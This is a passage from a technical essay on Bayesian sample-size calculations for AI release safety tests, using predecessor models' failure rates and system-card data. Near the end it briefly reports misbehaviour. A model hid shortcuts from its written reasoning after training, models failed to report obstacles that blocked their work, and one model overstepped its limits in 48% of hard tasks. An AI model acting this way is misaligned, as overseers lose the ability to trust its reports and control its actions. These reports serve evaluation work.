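Each part also moves the estimate back towards the predecessor's result, by a fraction of the distance equal to the variance of the new measurement divided by the variance of the difference. This fraction is 0.085/0.1505, or 56%, for the narrow part and 4% for the wide part. Weighting these by 93% and 7% gives 53%, which is close to the 56% for the narrow part alone, so the mixture meets Gagnon's requirement.

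If the new result is 1.5 above the old one (a failure rate of 8.4%), the heights of the curves are 0.0006 and 0.16. The probability of the narrow part then falls to 1.4%, and the pull is only about 5%.

The single normal has τ² = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.432 and ξ² = 0.4575. Its pull is 0.085/(0.4575 + 0.085), or 16%. The pull does not depend on the observed difference, so it is 16% in both cases. The table also includes two results between these cases.

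| New result on 600 items | Pull, full mixture | Pull, single normal | Estimate, full mixture | Estimate, single normal | Posterior standard deviation, full mixture | Posterior standard deviation, single normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 53% | 16% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 4.0% | 44% | 16% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5.8% | 18% | 16% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 8.4% | 5% | 16% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

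(The standard deviations are in log-odds.)

At a failure rate of 8.4%, the single normal makes a much worse model look somewhat better than it is. Statisticians usually worry about this weakness, but it would hardly matter to this developer, because the estimate of 6.7% is still far above the 4% limit. Fixing the information per item at 0.0196 also exaggerates the weakness. An item carries about 0.077 at a failure rate of 8.4%, which reduces the pulls to about 5% for the single normal and 1% for the mixture.

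The row for 4.0% matters more because 4% is the limit. If a new model fails exactly 4% of the 600 items, the probability that its true rate is 4% or more would be 50% without any borrowing. The single normal lowers this to 34%, and the full mixture lowers it to 13%. (With the information recalculated at 4%, the two figures are 38% and 19%.) The full mixture borrows more than the single normal until the new result reaches about 6%, so it is the less cautious choice at the 4% limit.

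This happens because the larger variance dominates the average. The narrow part alone would carry as much information as about 780 new items and the wide part as much as about 25, but the single normal carries only as much as 112. A developer who uses it gives up most of the borrowed information before seeing the new data, in return for protection that does not depend on those data. If the new model turns out to be similar to the earlier one, the developer will have erred on the side of caution by running more test items than necessary.

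### How wide to make the wide part

Weru and colleagues warn against making the wide part extremely wide to minimize the information it adds, because doing so leads to Lindley's paradox. A very wide distribution spreads its probability so thinly that it gives a low density to any particular result, including a moderately surprising one. The narrow part then fits the result better by comparison and keeps a high probability when that probability should fall.

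In the simplified mixture, raising the variance of the wide part from 2 to 101, the value Whitehead and colleagues used, increases the pull at a new result of 4% from 44% to 54%. The probability that the true rate is at or above the limit falls from 13% to 4% (or from 19% to 8% with the information recalculated). In the single normal, the same change has the opposite effect, raising the average variance to about 20 and reducing the borrowed items from 112 to between two and three. A wide part that is harmless in the sample-size formula can therefore be dangerous in a full mixture, so a developer who moves from one to the other has to choose its variance again.

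One proposal in the literature is a unit-information prior, which carries as much information as a single observation. It does not suit a release test with a low failure rate. One item here carries only 0.0196 units of information, so the prior would have a variance of 51 and a standard deviation of about 7 in log-odds, and the pull at 4% would be 53%. A variance of 2 already allows the failure rate to rise to about 25%, which is wide enough for most purposes.

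The centre of the wide part must also be chosen, and Weru and colleagues found that this choice can strongly affect errors in testing and estimation. One option they examine is to centre it on the boundary of the hypothesis under test, which for a release test would be the 4% limit. In the example, this raises the probability at a new result of 4% only from 13% to 15%, because a distribution this wide covers both centres about equally well.

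### The price of keeping the full mixture

Zheng and colleagues made the normal approximation partly because normal priors from several earlier sources are easy to combine, which does not matter with only one earlier model. Their other reason was to get a sample-size formula. Whitehead and colleagues say that a fully Bayesian treatment would keep the whole distribution of ν, and that they simplified it for the same reason.

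With a single normal prior, the posterior precision after n new items is 1/ξ² + 0.0196n. This does not depend on the new result, so the developer can choose a precision and solve for n before running any items. With the full mixture, the width of the posterior does depend on the new result. Its standard deviation ranges from 0.20 to 0.37 in the table. At a new result of 5.8%, it is larger than the 0.29 that the 600 items would give with no prior, because the data leave it unclear whether the narrow or the wide part of the mixture is right. In more extreme cases the posterior can have two peaks, which Weru and colleagues regard as a sign of unresolved conflict between the prior and the data.

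No single n can therefore guarantee a given width, so the developer has to find the sample size by simulation. The developer chooses a candidate n and a true failure rate, draws many random sets of results, computes the posterior for each, and counts how often the test reaches a clear decision. The developer then repeats this for other true rates and adjusts n until the counts are acceptable. With two normal components, each posterior takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The t mixture needs numerical methods, although Weru and colleagues avoid these by approximating a t distribution with a larger mixture of normal distributions. The RBesT package, which Weber and colleagues wrote for the statistical language R, can evaluate designs with mixture priors and also work directly with counts of failures.

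If a developer plans the test with the single normal but analyses it with the full mixture, the formula's guarantee no longer holds. Whitehead and colleagues note that an analysis that borrows less than planned may fail to reach a decision, while one that borrows more has a higher risk of bias. In the example, the mixture would borrow less than the single normal at 8.4% and more at 4%. Whitehead and colleagues consider simulation generally necessary even for designs that use their formula throughout, so using the single normal saves effort in finding n, but the developer still has to check how the test performs.

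## Calculating the number of new items

With the single normal prior, the posterior precision after n new items is 1/ξ² + 0.0196n. Most of the developer's work is choosing the required precision, after which solving for n takes one line of algebra.

### How much precision is enough

Zheng and colleagues work with three criteria from the earlier literature on Bayesian sample sizes:

- Average coverage: fix the length ℓ of an interval around the estimate, and run enough items that it contains the true value with, say, 95% probability on average.
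- Average length: fix the probability at 95%, and run enough items that the interval is no longer than ℓ on average.
- Average posterior variance: run enough items that the variance of the posterior is no more than a chosen value ε on average.

The averages cover every result the test might produce, each weighted by its probability under the prior. With the single normal prior and fixed information per item, the width is the same for every result, so no averaging is needed.

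The first two criteria then become the same condition. An interval of length ℓ reaches ℓ/2 to each side of the estimate, and a normal posterior has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So ℓ/2 has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations, which gives

required precision = 4 × 1.96² / ℓ².

For the third criterion, the required precision is simply 1/ε. An interval of length 1 in log-odds requires a precision of 15.37, and so does a posterior variance of 0.065. Choosing between the criteria therefore matters much less than choosing ℓ. (The same requirement appears in a 1997 rule by Adcock, which Pan and Banerjee (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination*, express as a margin of error equal to half of ℓ.)

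Zheng and colleagues point out that there is no convention for choosing ℓ and suggest settling it with someone who knows the field. In a release test, the 4% limit can guide the choice. With ℓ at 1, an estimate of 2% has an interval from 1.2% to 3.3%, which is entirely below the limit. With ℓ at 1.43, the upper end of the interval would reach 4%, so with any larger ℓ the test could not clear a model that performed exactly as well as its predecessor.

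#### Asking for a verdict

Whitehead and colleagues choose a sample large enough that one of two verdicts on the treatment, effective or futile, is certain to apply. The treatment counts as effective if the posterior probability that it has any benefit is at least η, and as futile if the posterior probability that its benefit is no more than some worthwhile amount δ is at least ζ.

This sounds as if it should depend on the result, but it doesn't. Write d for the posterior mean of the benefit and σ for its standard deviation. The first verdict applies if d/σ is at least z(η), the point on the standard normal curve with probability η below it. The second applies if (δ − d)/σ is at least z(ζ). Adding the two left-hand sides gives δ/σ, and d has cancelled out. If δ/σ is at least z(η) + z(ζ), the two conditions cannot both fail, so

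required precision = ((z(η) + z(ζ)) / δ)².

For a release test, the first verdict could be that the failure rate is below the 4% limit, and the second that it is above the predecessor's 2%. The distance δ between those rates is 0.714 in log-odds. With η at 95% and ζ at 80%, the values in Whitehead and colleagues' example, the required precision is 12.1, which takes 620 items without borrowing. Raising η to 97.5% increases this to about 786 items, nearly the same number as an interval of length 1 requires.

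The second verdict, "probably above 2%", is awkward for a release committee because a true failure rate of 3% would be acceptable. With 620 items, the model passes if its estimated failure rate is about 2.5% or lower, but it gets the second verdict at 2.6%. I would read this verdict only as "not shown to be under the limit".

Whitehead and colleagues also warn against treating η and ζ as the error rates of a conventional test, even though a conventional calculation with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power gives the same sample size when there is no borrowing. In each of eight scenarios, all 10,000 of their simulated trials reached a verdict, as the algebra guarantees. But a verdict can be wrong, so a developer has to check the false-pass rate separately.

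### The formula for a failure rate

Setting the posterior precision equal to the required precision and solving for n gives

n ≥ (required precision − 1/ξ²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the failure rate assumed for planning. Whitehead and colleagues reach this formula in appendix C of their preprint, where the misprinted variance of the log-odds does not affect it.

In the running example, a 95% interval of length 1 needs 15.37/0.0196 = 784 items without borrowing. The table shows how much the predecessor's 2,000 items reduce this number for three values of the between-release standard deviation τ. The second column converts τ into the factor by which the odds of failure could rise or fall from one model to the next, with 95% probability.

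| τ | Plausible change in the odds | ξ² | Borrowed items | New items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | any | none | 0 | 784 |
| 0.5 | up to 2.7 times | 0.276 | 185 | 599 |
| 0.3 | up to 1.8 times | 0.116 | 442 | 343 |
| 0.2 | up to 1.5 times | 0.066 | 779 | 6 |

The number of new items is extremely sensitive to τ. Allowing for the odds to change by a factor of 1.8 requires 343 new items, while a factor of 1.5 requires only 6. Few people could say with confidence which factor is right, so evaluators may be tempted to choose the smaller one. Zheng, Grayling and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian sample size determination in basket trials borrowing information between subsets*, caution that the discount should reflect how similar the sources are thought to be, not the wish for a minimal sample.

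Borrowing also helps less as the target gets stricter, because the prior replaces a fixed number of items. An interval of length 0.5 needs four times the precision, or 3,136 items. With τ at 0.5, the prior still replaces only 185 of them, or 6% of the total, down from 24%. Comparing a few targets before choosing one is worthwhile. In one of Zheng and colleagues' configurations, shortening the interval from 0.65 to 0.60 raised the sample only from 23 patients to 28.

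#### If the new model does not fail 2% of the time

The calculation assumes the information per item at a 2% failure rate, but the new model's true rate is not yet known. If it is 4%, each item provides 0.0384, nearly twice as much information. A test of 784 items without borrowing would then give an interval of length 0.71, well below the planned length. At τ = 0.5, the same prior would be equivalent to 95 new items instead of 185, because its precision stays the same while the information per item increases.

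If the true rate is 1%, the test is less precise than planned. Each item then provides 0.0099 units of information about the log-odds, and the interval has length 1.4 on that scale. This matters little, because an estimate of 1% would have an interval from about 0.5% to 2.0%, still far below the limit. A planning value of 2% is therefore reasonable here, because the test is more precise than planned for a model near the limit and loses precision only for a model well below it. However, the normal approximation is less reliable with only about eight failures. For much rarer failures, a developer needs a different calculation, such as the number of items a model must complete without any failure.

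### The cap on borrowed items

However small the sampling variance s² becomes, the precision of the prior, 1/(s² + τ²), can never exceed 1/τ². Dividing by the information per item gives the cap:

borrowed items < 1 / (τ² × p(1 − p)).

At τ = 0.5 this is 1/(0.25 × 0.0196), or 204 items. It is 567 at τ = 0.3 and about 1,276 at τ = 0.2.

There is a simple way to see how close a given predecessor comes to its cap. If it took N items, its sampling variance is 1/(N × p(1 − p)), and a little rearranging turns the formula for the prior into

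1/borrowed items = 1/N + 1/cap.

A predecessor with as many items as the cap is therefore worth half the cap.

| Items taken by the predecessor | Borrowed at τ = 0.5 | Borrowed at τ = 0.3 | Borrowed at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 145 | 266 | 359 |
| 2,000 | 185 | 442 | 779 |
| 20,000 | 202 | 551 | 1,199 |
| No limit | 204 | 567 | 1,276 |

At τ = 0.5, ten times as much testing of the old model would reduce the number of new items by 17. Even if the developer knew the old model's failure rate exactly, the new model would still need 580 of the 784 items. Past a certain point, only better evidence about τ makes the old results more useful.

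The developer can also use the cap to check quickly whether borrowing is worthwhile. If the cap is small compared with the number of items required, the developer can skip the rest of the method and run the full test.

### When the formula gives zero or less

If the prior is at least as precise as the target, the formula returns zero or a negative number. In the running example, this happens when τ falls below about 0.199. At τ = 0.15, the prior is worth 1,063 items, 279 more than the test requires.

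In their preprint, Zheng and colleagues say that in theory no new experiment is then needed. In the published version, they say more cautiously that little or no new information would be required. Neither reading is acceptable for a release test. The formula controls the width of the posterior but gives no information about the new model's actual failure rate. A negative answer means that the developer has assumed enough similarity to make testing redundant, when a large part of the test's purpose is to find out whether the new model is similar.

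Six items are hardly better than none. Suppose that τ is 0.2 and the new model fails three of its six items. A model exactly at the 4% limit would fail three or more only about once in 850 tests. Yet with the information per item fixed at 0.0196, the estimate rises from 2.00% to 2.06%. Recalculating the information for a 50% failure rate raises the estimate to 2.8%, which is still under the limit. A release based on this calculation would go ahead, although anyone looking at the transcripts would stop it.

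Pan and Banerjee describe the general problem in terms of assurance, which is the probability, before any data arrive, that a study will support the hoped-for conclusion. If the study uses the same prior to predict the data and to analyse them, a very precise prior determines the conclusion in advance, while a very vague one keeps the assurance at 50% or below, however large the sample.

The running example shows the first effect. Here, the model passes the test if the whole 95% interval lies below 4%. Before the test, the probability of a pass is 68% with τ = 0.5 and 599 items, 83% with τ = 0.3 and 343 items, and practically 100% with τ = 0.2 and 6 items, so the 6-item test is very unlikely to change anyone's mind.

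Pan and Banerjee address this problem with two priors. A design prior describes the models that the developer expects to encounter and is used to generate the simulated results, while a separate analysis prior is used in the final calculation. The usual frequentist sample size is the special case in which the design prior is exact and the analysis prior is completely vague. Zheng and colleagues deliberately use a single prior for both purposes, which keeps the method simple but gives the developer no warning when the prior already determines the conclusion.

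A cruder protection is to set a minimum number of new items that no prior can reduce. One sensible minimum is half of the full size, here 392 items, with the prior never counting for more than the other half. A developer who believed in τ = 0.2 would then have to widen the prior to about τ = 0.32. If the new model failed 10% of its 392 items, the estimate would be 4.5%, which is above the limit, even with the information per item kept at 0.0196. The choice of one half is arbitrary, but it guarantees that the new model's behaviour counts for at least as much as its predecessor's.

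### What the published examples save

The worked example in Zheng and colleagues' paper, based on the trial in polyarteritis nodosa, combines five hypothetical sets of expert opinion into one prior with a variance of 0.154. The new trial has two equal groups and the variance of the outcome is fixed at 0.35, so n patients in total contribute a precision of n/(4 × 0.35). A 95% interval of length 0.65 requires a precision of 36.4, of which the prior supplies 6.5. The total is then

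4 × 0.35 × (36.37 − 6.49) = 41.8 patients.

With no prior at all, the same formula gives 50.9, so the expert opinion saves about nine patients, or 18%.

For the posterior-variance criterion with ε at 0.03, Zheng and colleagues print 32.2 patients in both the preprint and the journal, but their formula gives 4 × 0.35 × (33.33 − 6.49) = 37.6. An outcome variance of 0.30 instead of 0.35 would give 32.2, so the printed figure may be left over from an earlier version of the example. The other figures that I recalculated, including 27.6 patients for the same criterion with an unknown outcome variance, agree with the formulas. A program tested on this example should return 37.6.

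The paper reports a saving of up to two-thirds in sample size when the past sources agree with one another. The saving was smaller when they disagreed. In one such configuration, the average-coverage sample size fell from 232.2 patients to 116.8, about half. Both results come from calculations with unknown outcome variance, and I don't think they carry over to release tests.

Most of the saving comes from how Zheng and colleagues treat the unknown outcome variance. They link it to the variance of the prior, and in these calculations its average value is three times the prior variance. A more precise prior therefore also implies less variation between patients, which reduces the number the trial needs. With the outcome variance held at 0.35, the same formula gives 46.2 patients instead of 48.4 in the configuration where the sources disagree, a saving of 5%. In the first configuration where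 they agree, it gives 40.1 instead of 47.8, a saving of 16%.

The link also explains why, in the worked example, not knowing the variance reduces the average-coverage size from 41.8 patients to 30.7. Zheng and colleagues say that this looks counterintuitive and attribute it to the prior's information about the variance. The average-length criterion gives an even smaller size, 24, because short intervals can offset others that are too long.

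In a release test, the failure rate determines the information per item, so the developer has no separate variance to borrow information about. The fixed-variance calculation is therefore the right comparison, and its saving depends on how much the sources may differ from the new study. In the running example, the saving is 24% at τ = 0.5 and 56% at τ = 0.3. Whitehead and colleagues also fix the variance, and using seven earlier trials reduces their hypothetical Alzheimer's trial from 338 patients to 176, with relevance weights chosen for illustration.

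### Related prompts

These sizes all assume that the items are independent, which Whitehead and colleagues list among the conditions for their formula. Release tests often violate this assumption. A team may write 400 dangerous requests and then produce five wordings of each, or run the same agent task five times. A model that complies with one wording is more likely to comply with the others, so 2,000 such items provide less information than 2,000 unrelated ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) also relates the size of a safety benchmark to the number of approximately independent trials.

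The standard correction comes from surveys and trials that sample people in groups. Suppose that the items come in families of m, and that the outcomes of any two items in a family have correlation ρ. If a single outcome has variance v, the total for a family has variance

m × v + m(m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first term is what independent items would give, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within the family. The variance is therefore larger by the factor

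1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the developer has to multiply the number of items by the same factor to get the planned precision.

The predecessor's results can provide a rough value for ρ. The probability that two items in a family both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), so the developer can count such pairs and solve for ρ. Suppose that the 2,000 old items were 400 families of five, and that the 40 failures fell into 20 families: five with three failures, ten with two and five with one. Each family contains 10 pairs, which makes 4,000 pairs altogether, and in 25 of them both items failed. Independent items would have produced between one and two such pairs. The estimate is

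ρ = (25/4,000 − 0.02²) / 0.0196 = 0.30,

and the correction factor is 1 + 4 × 0.30 = 2.2. Without borrowing, the test now needs 1,725 items instead of 784.

With borrowing, the correction applies to both the old and the new items. The predecessor's 2,000 items are worth only 909 independent ones, so its sampling variance rises from 0.0255 to 0.0561. At τ = 0.5, the prior is then worth 167 independent items instead of 185, and the new test has to supply the remaining 617. Multiplying by 2.2 gives 1,359 items, or 272 families of five. The prior loses little because τ² makes up most of its variance, so nearly all of the increase comes from correcting the new items.

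A developer who ignored the correction and ran 599 items would report an interval of length 1 when its correct length was 1.34. Adding more wordings of the same requests would not fix this, because a test with K families can never provide more information than K/ρ independent items. With 100 requests and ρ at 0.30, that limit is 333 items. If fresh requests cost no more than new wordings, the developer should prefer them.

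The estimate of ρ is uncertain because it comes from only 25 pairs in 15 families. ρ may also be different for the new model, for instance if safety training has made refusals more consistent across wordings. A developer who is unsure can set ρ to 1, the most cautious value, which treats each family as a single item. In the example, this would require 784 families without borrowing, which is demanding but doesn't depend on guessing the correlation.

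## Setting the degree of similarity

The size of the new test depends mostly on the between-release standard deviation τ. In the running example, lowering τ from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the new test from 343 items to 6. The developer can state τ directly, or choose the two parts of the gamma mixture and set it through the discrepancy weight w. The value can come from distances between earlier results, expert judgement, or measured changes between past releases. Measured changes are the best source, but they usually give only a rough estimate.

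### Distances between earlier results

Zheng and colleagues recommend basing w on a measure of how much earlier results differ, such as the Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 for two identical distributions and approaches 1 as they stop overlapping. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and variances s₁² and s₂²,

H² = 1 − √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The reasoning is that anyone who plans to borrow data from the old experiments already regards the new one as compatible with them. The new parameter should then differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other.

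That is sensible, but it requires at least two earlier models, and the Hellinger distance is a poor way to put it into practice. If two earlier models failed 2% and 3% of their items, the distance between their results is 0.32 with 200 items each, 0.80 with 2,000 each, and almost 1 with 20,000 each. The distance grows because more data make the two results easier to tell apart, so a developer who tested more thoroughly would borrow less. Unequal sample sizes also create a distance by themselves. Two models with the same failure rate are 0.32 apart if one took 500 items and the other 2,000. In one of Zheng and colleagues' hypothetical data sets, two sources with means of −0.26 and −0.15 have a distance of 0.41, nearly all of it from their different variances.

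Zheng and colleagues also admit that nobody can specify the weights correctly before the new data exist. They suggest revising w at interim analyses. In the running example, a first analysis after 200 new items would measure the change in log-odds with a standard error of 0.53, so only a change in the odds by a factor of about 2.8 or more would be distinguishable from chance. This analysis could detect a collapse in safety, but it couldn't distinguish a τ of 0.2 from a τ of 0.3, and the size of the test depends on that difference.

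### Expert judgement and rescaled weights

People who know how the developer trained the new model may have good reasons to expect it to behave like earlier models. A team at Google DeepMind reported that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than other stages such as reinforcement learning. If so, an expert judging a new Gemini model should first ask whether those two stages changed. The team did not want to extend the claim to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

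Turning such a judgement into a value of w is harder. The variance of the prior rises linearly with w, but the prior's information is the reciprocal of that variance. In Whitehead and colleagues' Alzheimer's example, which uses extreme components, the wide component has a variance of 101. With those components, a w of only 0.01 adds 1.01 to the predecessor's sampling variance of 0.0255, which reduces the prior from 2,000 borrowed items to 49. At w = 0.2 the prior is worth between two and three items, so an expert's answer of 0.2 leads to practically the same test as an answer of 0.9.

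In the Alzheimer's example, Whitehead and colleagues assumed that an expert had given the seven earlier trials weights between 0.40 and 0.95. Without rescaling, these weights would have reduced the new trial only from 338 patients to 332, although the expert considered one earlier trial 60% relevant and another 50%. Rescaling the weights reduced it to 176.

The rescaling takes three steps for each source:

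1. Calculate the precision of the prior at w = 0 and at w = 1, here called P₀ and P₁.
2. Draw a straight line between them, so that a stated weight w gives the precision P = (1 − w)P₀ + wP₁.
3. Find the raw weight w′ that produces this precision in the original formula. If v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the narrow and wide parts, then w′ = (1/P − s² − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀).

For the trial that the expert called 60% relevant, w′ came to 0.00051. No expert would have proposed that figure unaided, and Whitehead and colleagues say that it would be very difficult to elicit even from someone with substantial statistical knowledge. (The rescaled weights they print fit a wide part with a variance of about 1,010, not the stated 101. With 101, the rescaled trial needs about 174 patients, so the discrepancy matters little.)

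#### What a rescaled weight means

Rescaling makes w easy to state, but it also changes what w means. Suppose an expert calls the 2% predecessor "half relevant". With the same extreme components, P₀ is 39.2 and P₁ is close to zero, so the prior has a precision of 19.6 and is worth 1,000 new items. The full test needs only 784, so no new items would be required. The same is true if the expert calls the predecessor "40% relevant".

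The expert probably didn't mean this. A prior worth 1,000 items corresponds to a τ of 0.16, which implies a 95% probability that the odds of failure change by a factor of no more than about 1.4. Few people would describe such a close match as half relevant.

When the narrow part has almost no variance and the wide part has a great deal, the rescaled precision is about (1 − w)/s², and the number of borrowed items is (1 − w) times the predecessor's whole sample. A power prior that raises the old likelihood to the power 1 − w gives the same result. Here τ no longer caps the number of borrowed items. If the predecessor had been tested on 20,000 items, treating them as "half relevant" would count them as 10,000 new ones.

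Something similar happens in the Alzheimer's example. The expert rated one trial least relevant, at 5%, so that it would count least, but it supplies about 40% of the borrowed information, more than any other trial. It had only 30 patients, but its listed standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.55 make it look so precise that it contributes a lot of information even at 5% relevance. The other trials' standard deviations range from 2 to 7.7, so these two figures may really be standard errors.

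The wording of the question also matters. Whitehead and colleagues later described the weight as a percentage of information, which fits the rescaled weight better than the preprint's "probability". An expert who sees a 50% chance that the old result is irrelevant has not said that half of the old items should count. With the extreme components, a w of 0.5 means borrowing one item under the raw formula and 1,000 under the rescaled formula.

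Giving the narrow part a realistic variance restores the cap, though the evaluator still has to justify the value chosen. With a variance of 0.09 for the narrow part (a τ of 0.3), a variance of 2 for the wide part and a rescaled w of 0.5, the results from a predecessor with 2,000 items count as 233 items, and those from one with 20,000 count as 288.

It is simpler to ask experts about τ directly, with a question such as "Within what factor, up or down, would you expect the change in the odds of failure to stay in 19 releases out of 20?" Dividing the natural logarithm of the answer by 1.96 gives τ. In the running example, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to 747 borrowed items, a factor of 2 to 339, and a factor of 3 to 150. The answer is still a guess, but unlike a weight, it can be compared with the changes seen in past releases.

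### Measured changes between past releases

If a developer has run the same test on several successive models, the changes in log-odds between them directly measure how much models vary. Recent system cards contain enough data for a rough calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares five successive flagship reasoning models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

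On requests about violent crime, the five models failed 4.5%, 2.5%, 2.9%, 6.0% and 6.6% of the time. In log-odds, the four changes from one model to the next are −0.61, +0.15, +0.76 and +0.10. If there is no trend, the estimate of τ² is the average of their squares, 0.245, and τ is about 0.50. The same calculation for other categories gives very different estimates. The caps in the table use the running example's information of 0.0196 per item.

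| Behaviour | Failure rates, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimate of τ | Cap on borrowed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7%, 6.0%, 6.7%, 5.6%, 5.2% | 0.13 | about 2,900 |
| Gore | 20.0%, 12.3%, 16.9%, 20.0%, 29.2% | 0.44 | 267 |
| Violent crime | 4.5%, 2.5%, 2.9%, 6.0%, 6.6% | 0.50 | 208 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4%, 5.2%, 3.4%, 6.2%, 2.7% | 0.63 | 127 |
| Self-harm | 7.4%, 3.9%, 1.3%, 8.3%, 5.5% | 1.19 | 36 |

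The card has three more categories, but in each of them at least one model had no failures, and the log-odds of a zero failure rate are undefined. The usual correction is to add half a failure and half a success to each count. On extremism, where the scores are consistent with a set of 53 items, GPT-5.4 had no failures and GPT-5.5 had four. With the correction, the log-odds of failure rise by 2.3 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Adding a tenth instead of a half would make the rise 3.8, so the result depends mainly on an arbitrary choice.

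Sampling error inflates all these estimates. Two models with the same true failure rate will still get different scores, and the formula treats the difference as real change. To correct for this, a developer can subtract the sampling variances of both results from each squared change before averaging. OpenAI's table gives no item counts, but the gore scores are all consistent with whole numbers of failures out of 65 (13, 8, 11, 13 and 19). With so few items, independent sampling error alone would produce an average squared change of about 0.22, more than the observed 0.19, so the corrected estimate of τ² is below zero.

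The models may still have differed. They were presumably tested on the same items, which makes the error in a comparison smaller than this calculation assumes. OpenAI also singled out gore as the category where the GPT-5.6 models did not perform like their predecessors. When the correction reduces the estimate to zero, it is sensible to use the uncorrected estimate, which leads to less borrowing.

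The series also has to come from a single table. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model for everyday chats, failed 17.3% of the hate items. In a card from that August, it failed none. Anyone who joined the two tables would mistake the difference for a change between models. The May card also shows how noisy the data are. The failure rate on hate items rose from 9.6% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 17.3% with GPT-5.5 Instant, a change of 0.68 in log-odds, but OpenAI found no significant difference with a paired test, which uses only the items on which the two models disagree.

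#### How little four changes tell

Even with perfect measurements, four changes give only a rough estimate of τ. If the changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, the sum of their squares divided by τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. That ratio lies between 0.484 and 11.14 with 95% probability, so the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate.

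For an estimate of 0.50, the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.44, so the cap of 204 borrowed items could be anywhere from 25 to 568. Twenty changes would narrow the interval to 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate, but no developer has 20 comparable releases on an unchanged test. Results from several years ago also might not apply to models trained with today's methods.

A developer can build this uncertainty into the prior. Suppose that the only information about ν, the precision of the change, comes from k past changes. Starting from the standard uninformative prior, proportional to 1/ν, Bayes' theorem gives

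ν ~ Gamma(k/2, S/2),

where S is the sum of the squared changes. This can replace the invented narrow part of the gamma mixture. Its variance, from the formula b/(a − 1), is S/(k − 2). For the violent-crime series, S is 0.98 and the variance is 0.49, twice the simple estimate. The running example's predecessor would then be worth 99 new items instead of 185, and the new test would need 685. With only two past changes the variance is infinite, so the formula allows no borrowing at all.

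This approach also gives the experts a question they can answer. The narrow part now describes ordinary releases, and w is the probability that the new release is unlike any of them, perhaps because the developer has changed the pretraining data or removed a stage of safety training. With a wide part whose variance is 2, setting w at 0.1 lowers the number of borrowed items from 99 to 77, and setting it at 0.2 lowers the number to 62. The number still falls unevenly as w rises, but raw weights no longer remove the prior's influence, because the two parts differ less. The weights therefore need little rescaling.

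### Different behaviours, different changes

The estimates in the table range from 0.13 to 1.19. Some of the spread may come from different numbers of items, but if all five behaviours were equally variable, chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. Averaging them into one τ would allow far too much borrowing for self-harm and too little for sexual content.

The τ for a behaviour doesn't carry over from one product line to another either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, compares GPT-5.3 Instant, the original GPT-5.5 Instant, its May and June updates, and an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their failure rates on sexual content were 11.2%, 16.4%, 1.1%, 3.0% and 8.6%, which give a τ of 1.64, compared with 0.13 for the same category in the reasoning models. The May update alone reduced the odds of failure by a factor of almost 18 without changing the model's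 version number. On requests about violent crime, the same five models give a τ of 0.44, close to the reasoning models' 0.50.

The newest releases show the same unevenness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer who had set one τ for all the tests, based on the overall results, would have borrowed too much from GPT-6 Astra's results in those two.

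Violation rates seem to change less between models on ordinary traffic than on these difficult test sets. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last answer in past conversations with GPT-5.5, and had GPT-5.5 do the same for comparison. On average, the two models broke the content rules about equally often. The only significant changes were a 40% increase in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a roughly 40% decrease in prohibited mental-health responses. These changes, about +0.3 and −0.5 in log-odds, nearly cancel out in the average, which is another reason to estimate τ for each behaviour separately.

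A small change in training can also make a new model behave unlike earlier ones. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, a shift of 1.5 in log-odds. With τ at 0.5, this shift is three standard deviations, which should happen about once in 400 releases. With τ at 0.3, it is five standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the prior.

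An expert who knew only that the developer had adjusted a penalty would probably have judged the two versions very similar. The results of a test that counted openly discussed shortcuts would have supported that judgement, and even shown an improvement. The wide part of the prior allows for the expert's mistake, provided that w is not zero. No value of τ protects against the problem with the test, because it would be measuring the wrong behaviour.

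Large improvements happen too. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A prior centred on 48% with a small τ would have made Astra look much more dangerous than its own results did.

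### A steady trend towards safer models

If safety training keeps improving, the changes in log-odds will mostly be negative, so the prior should not be centred on the predecessor's result. A natural correction is to add the average past change to the predecessor's log-odds. The average of k changes is uncertain, so the prior's variance becomes s² + τ²(1 + 1/k), where τ now measures the spread of the changes around their average.

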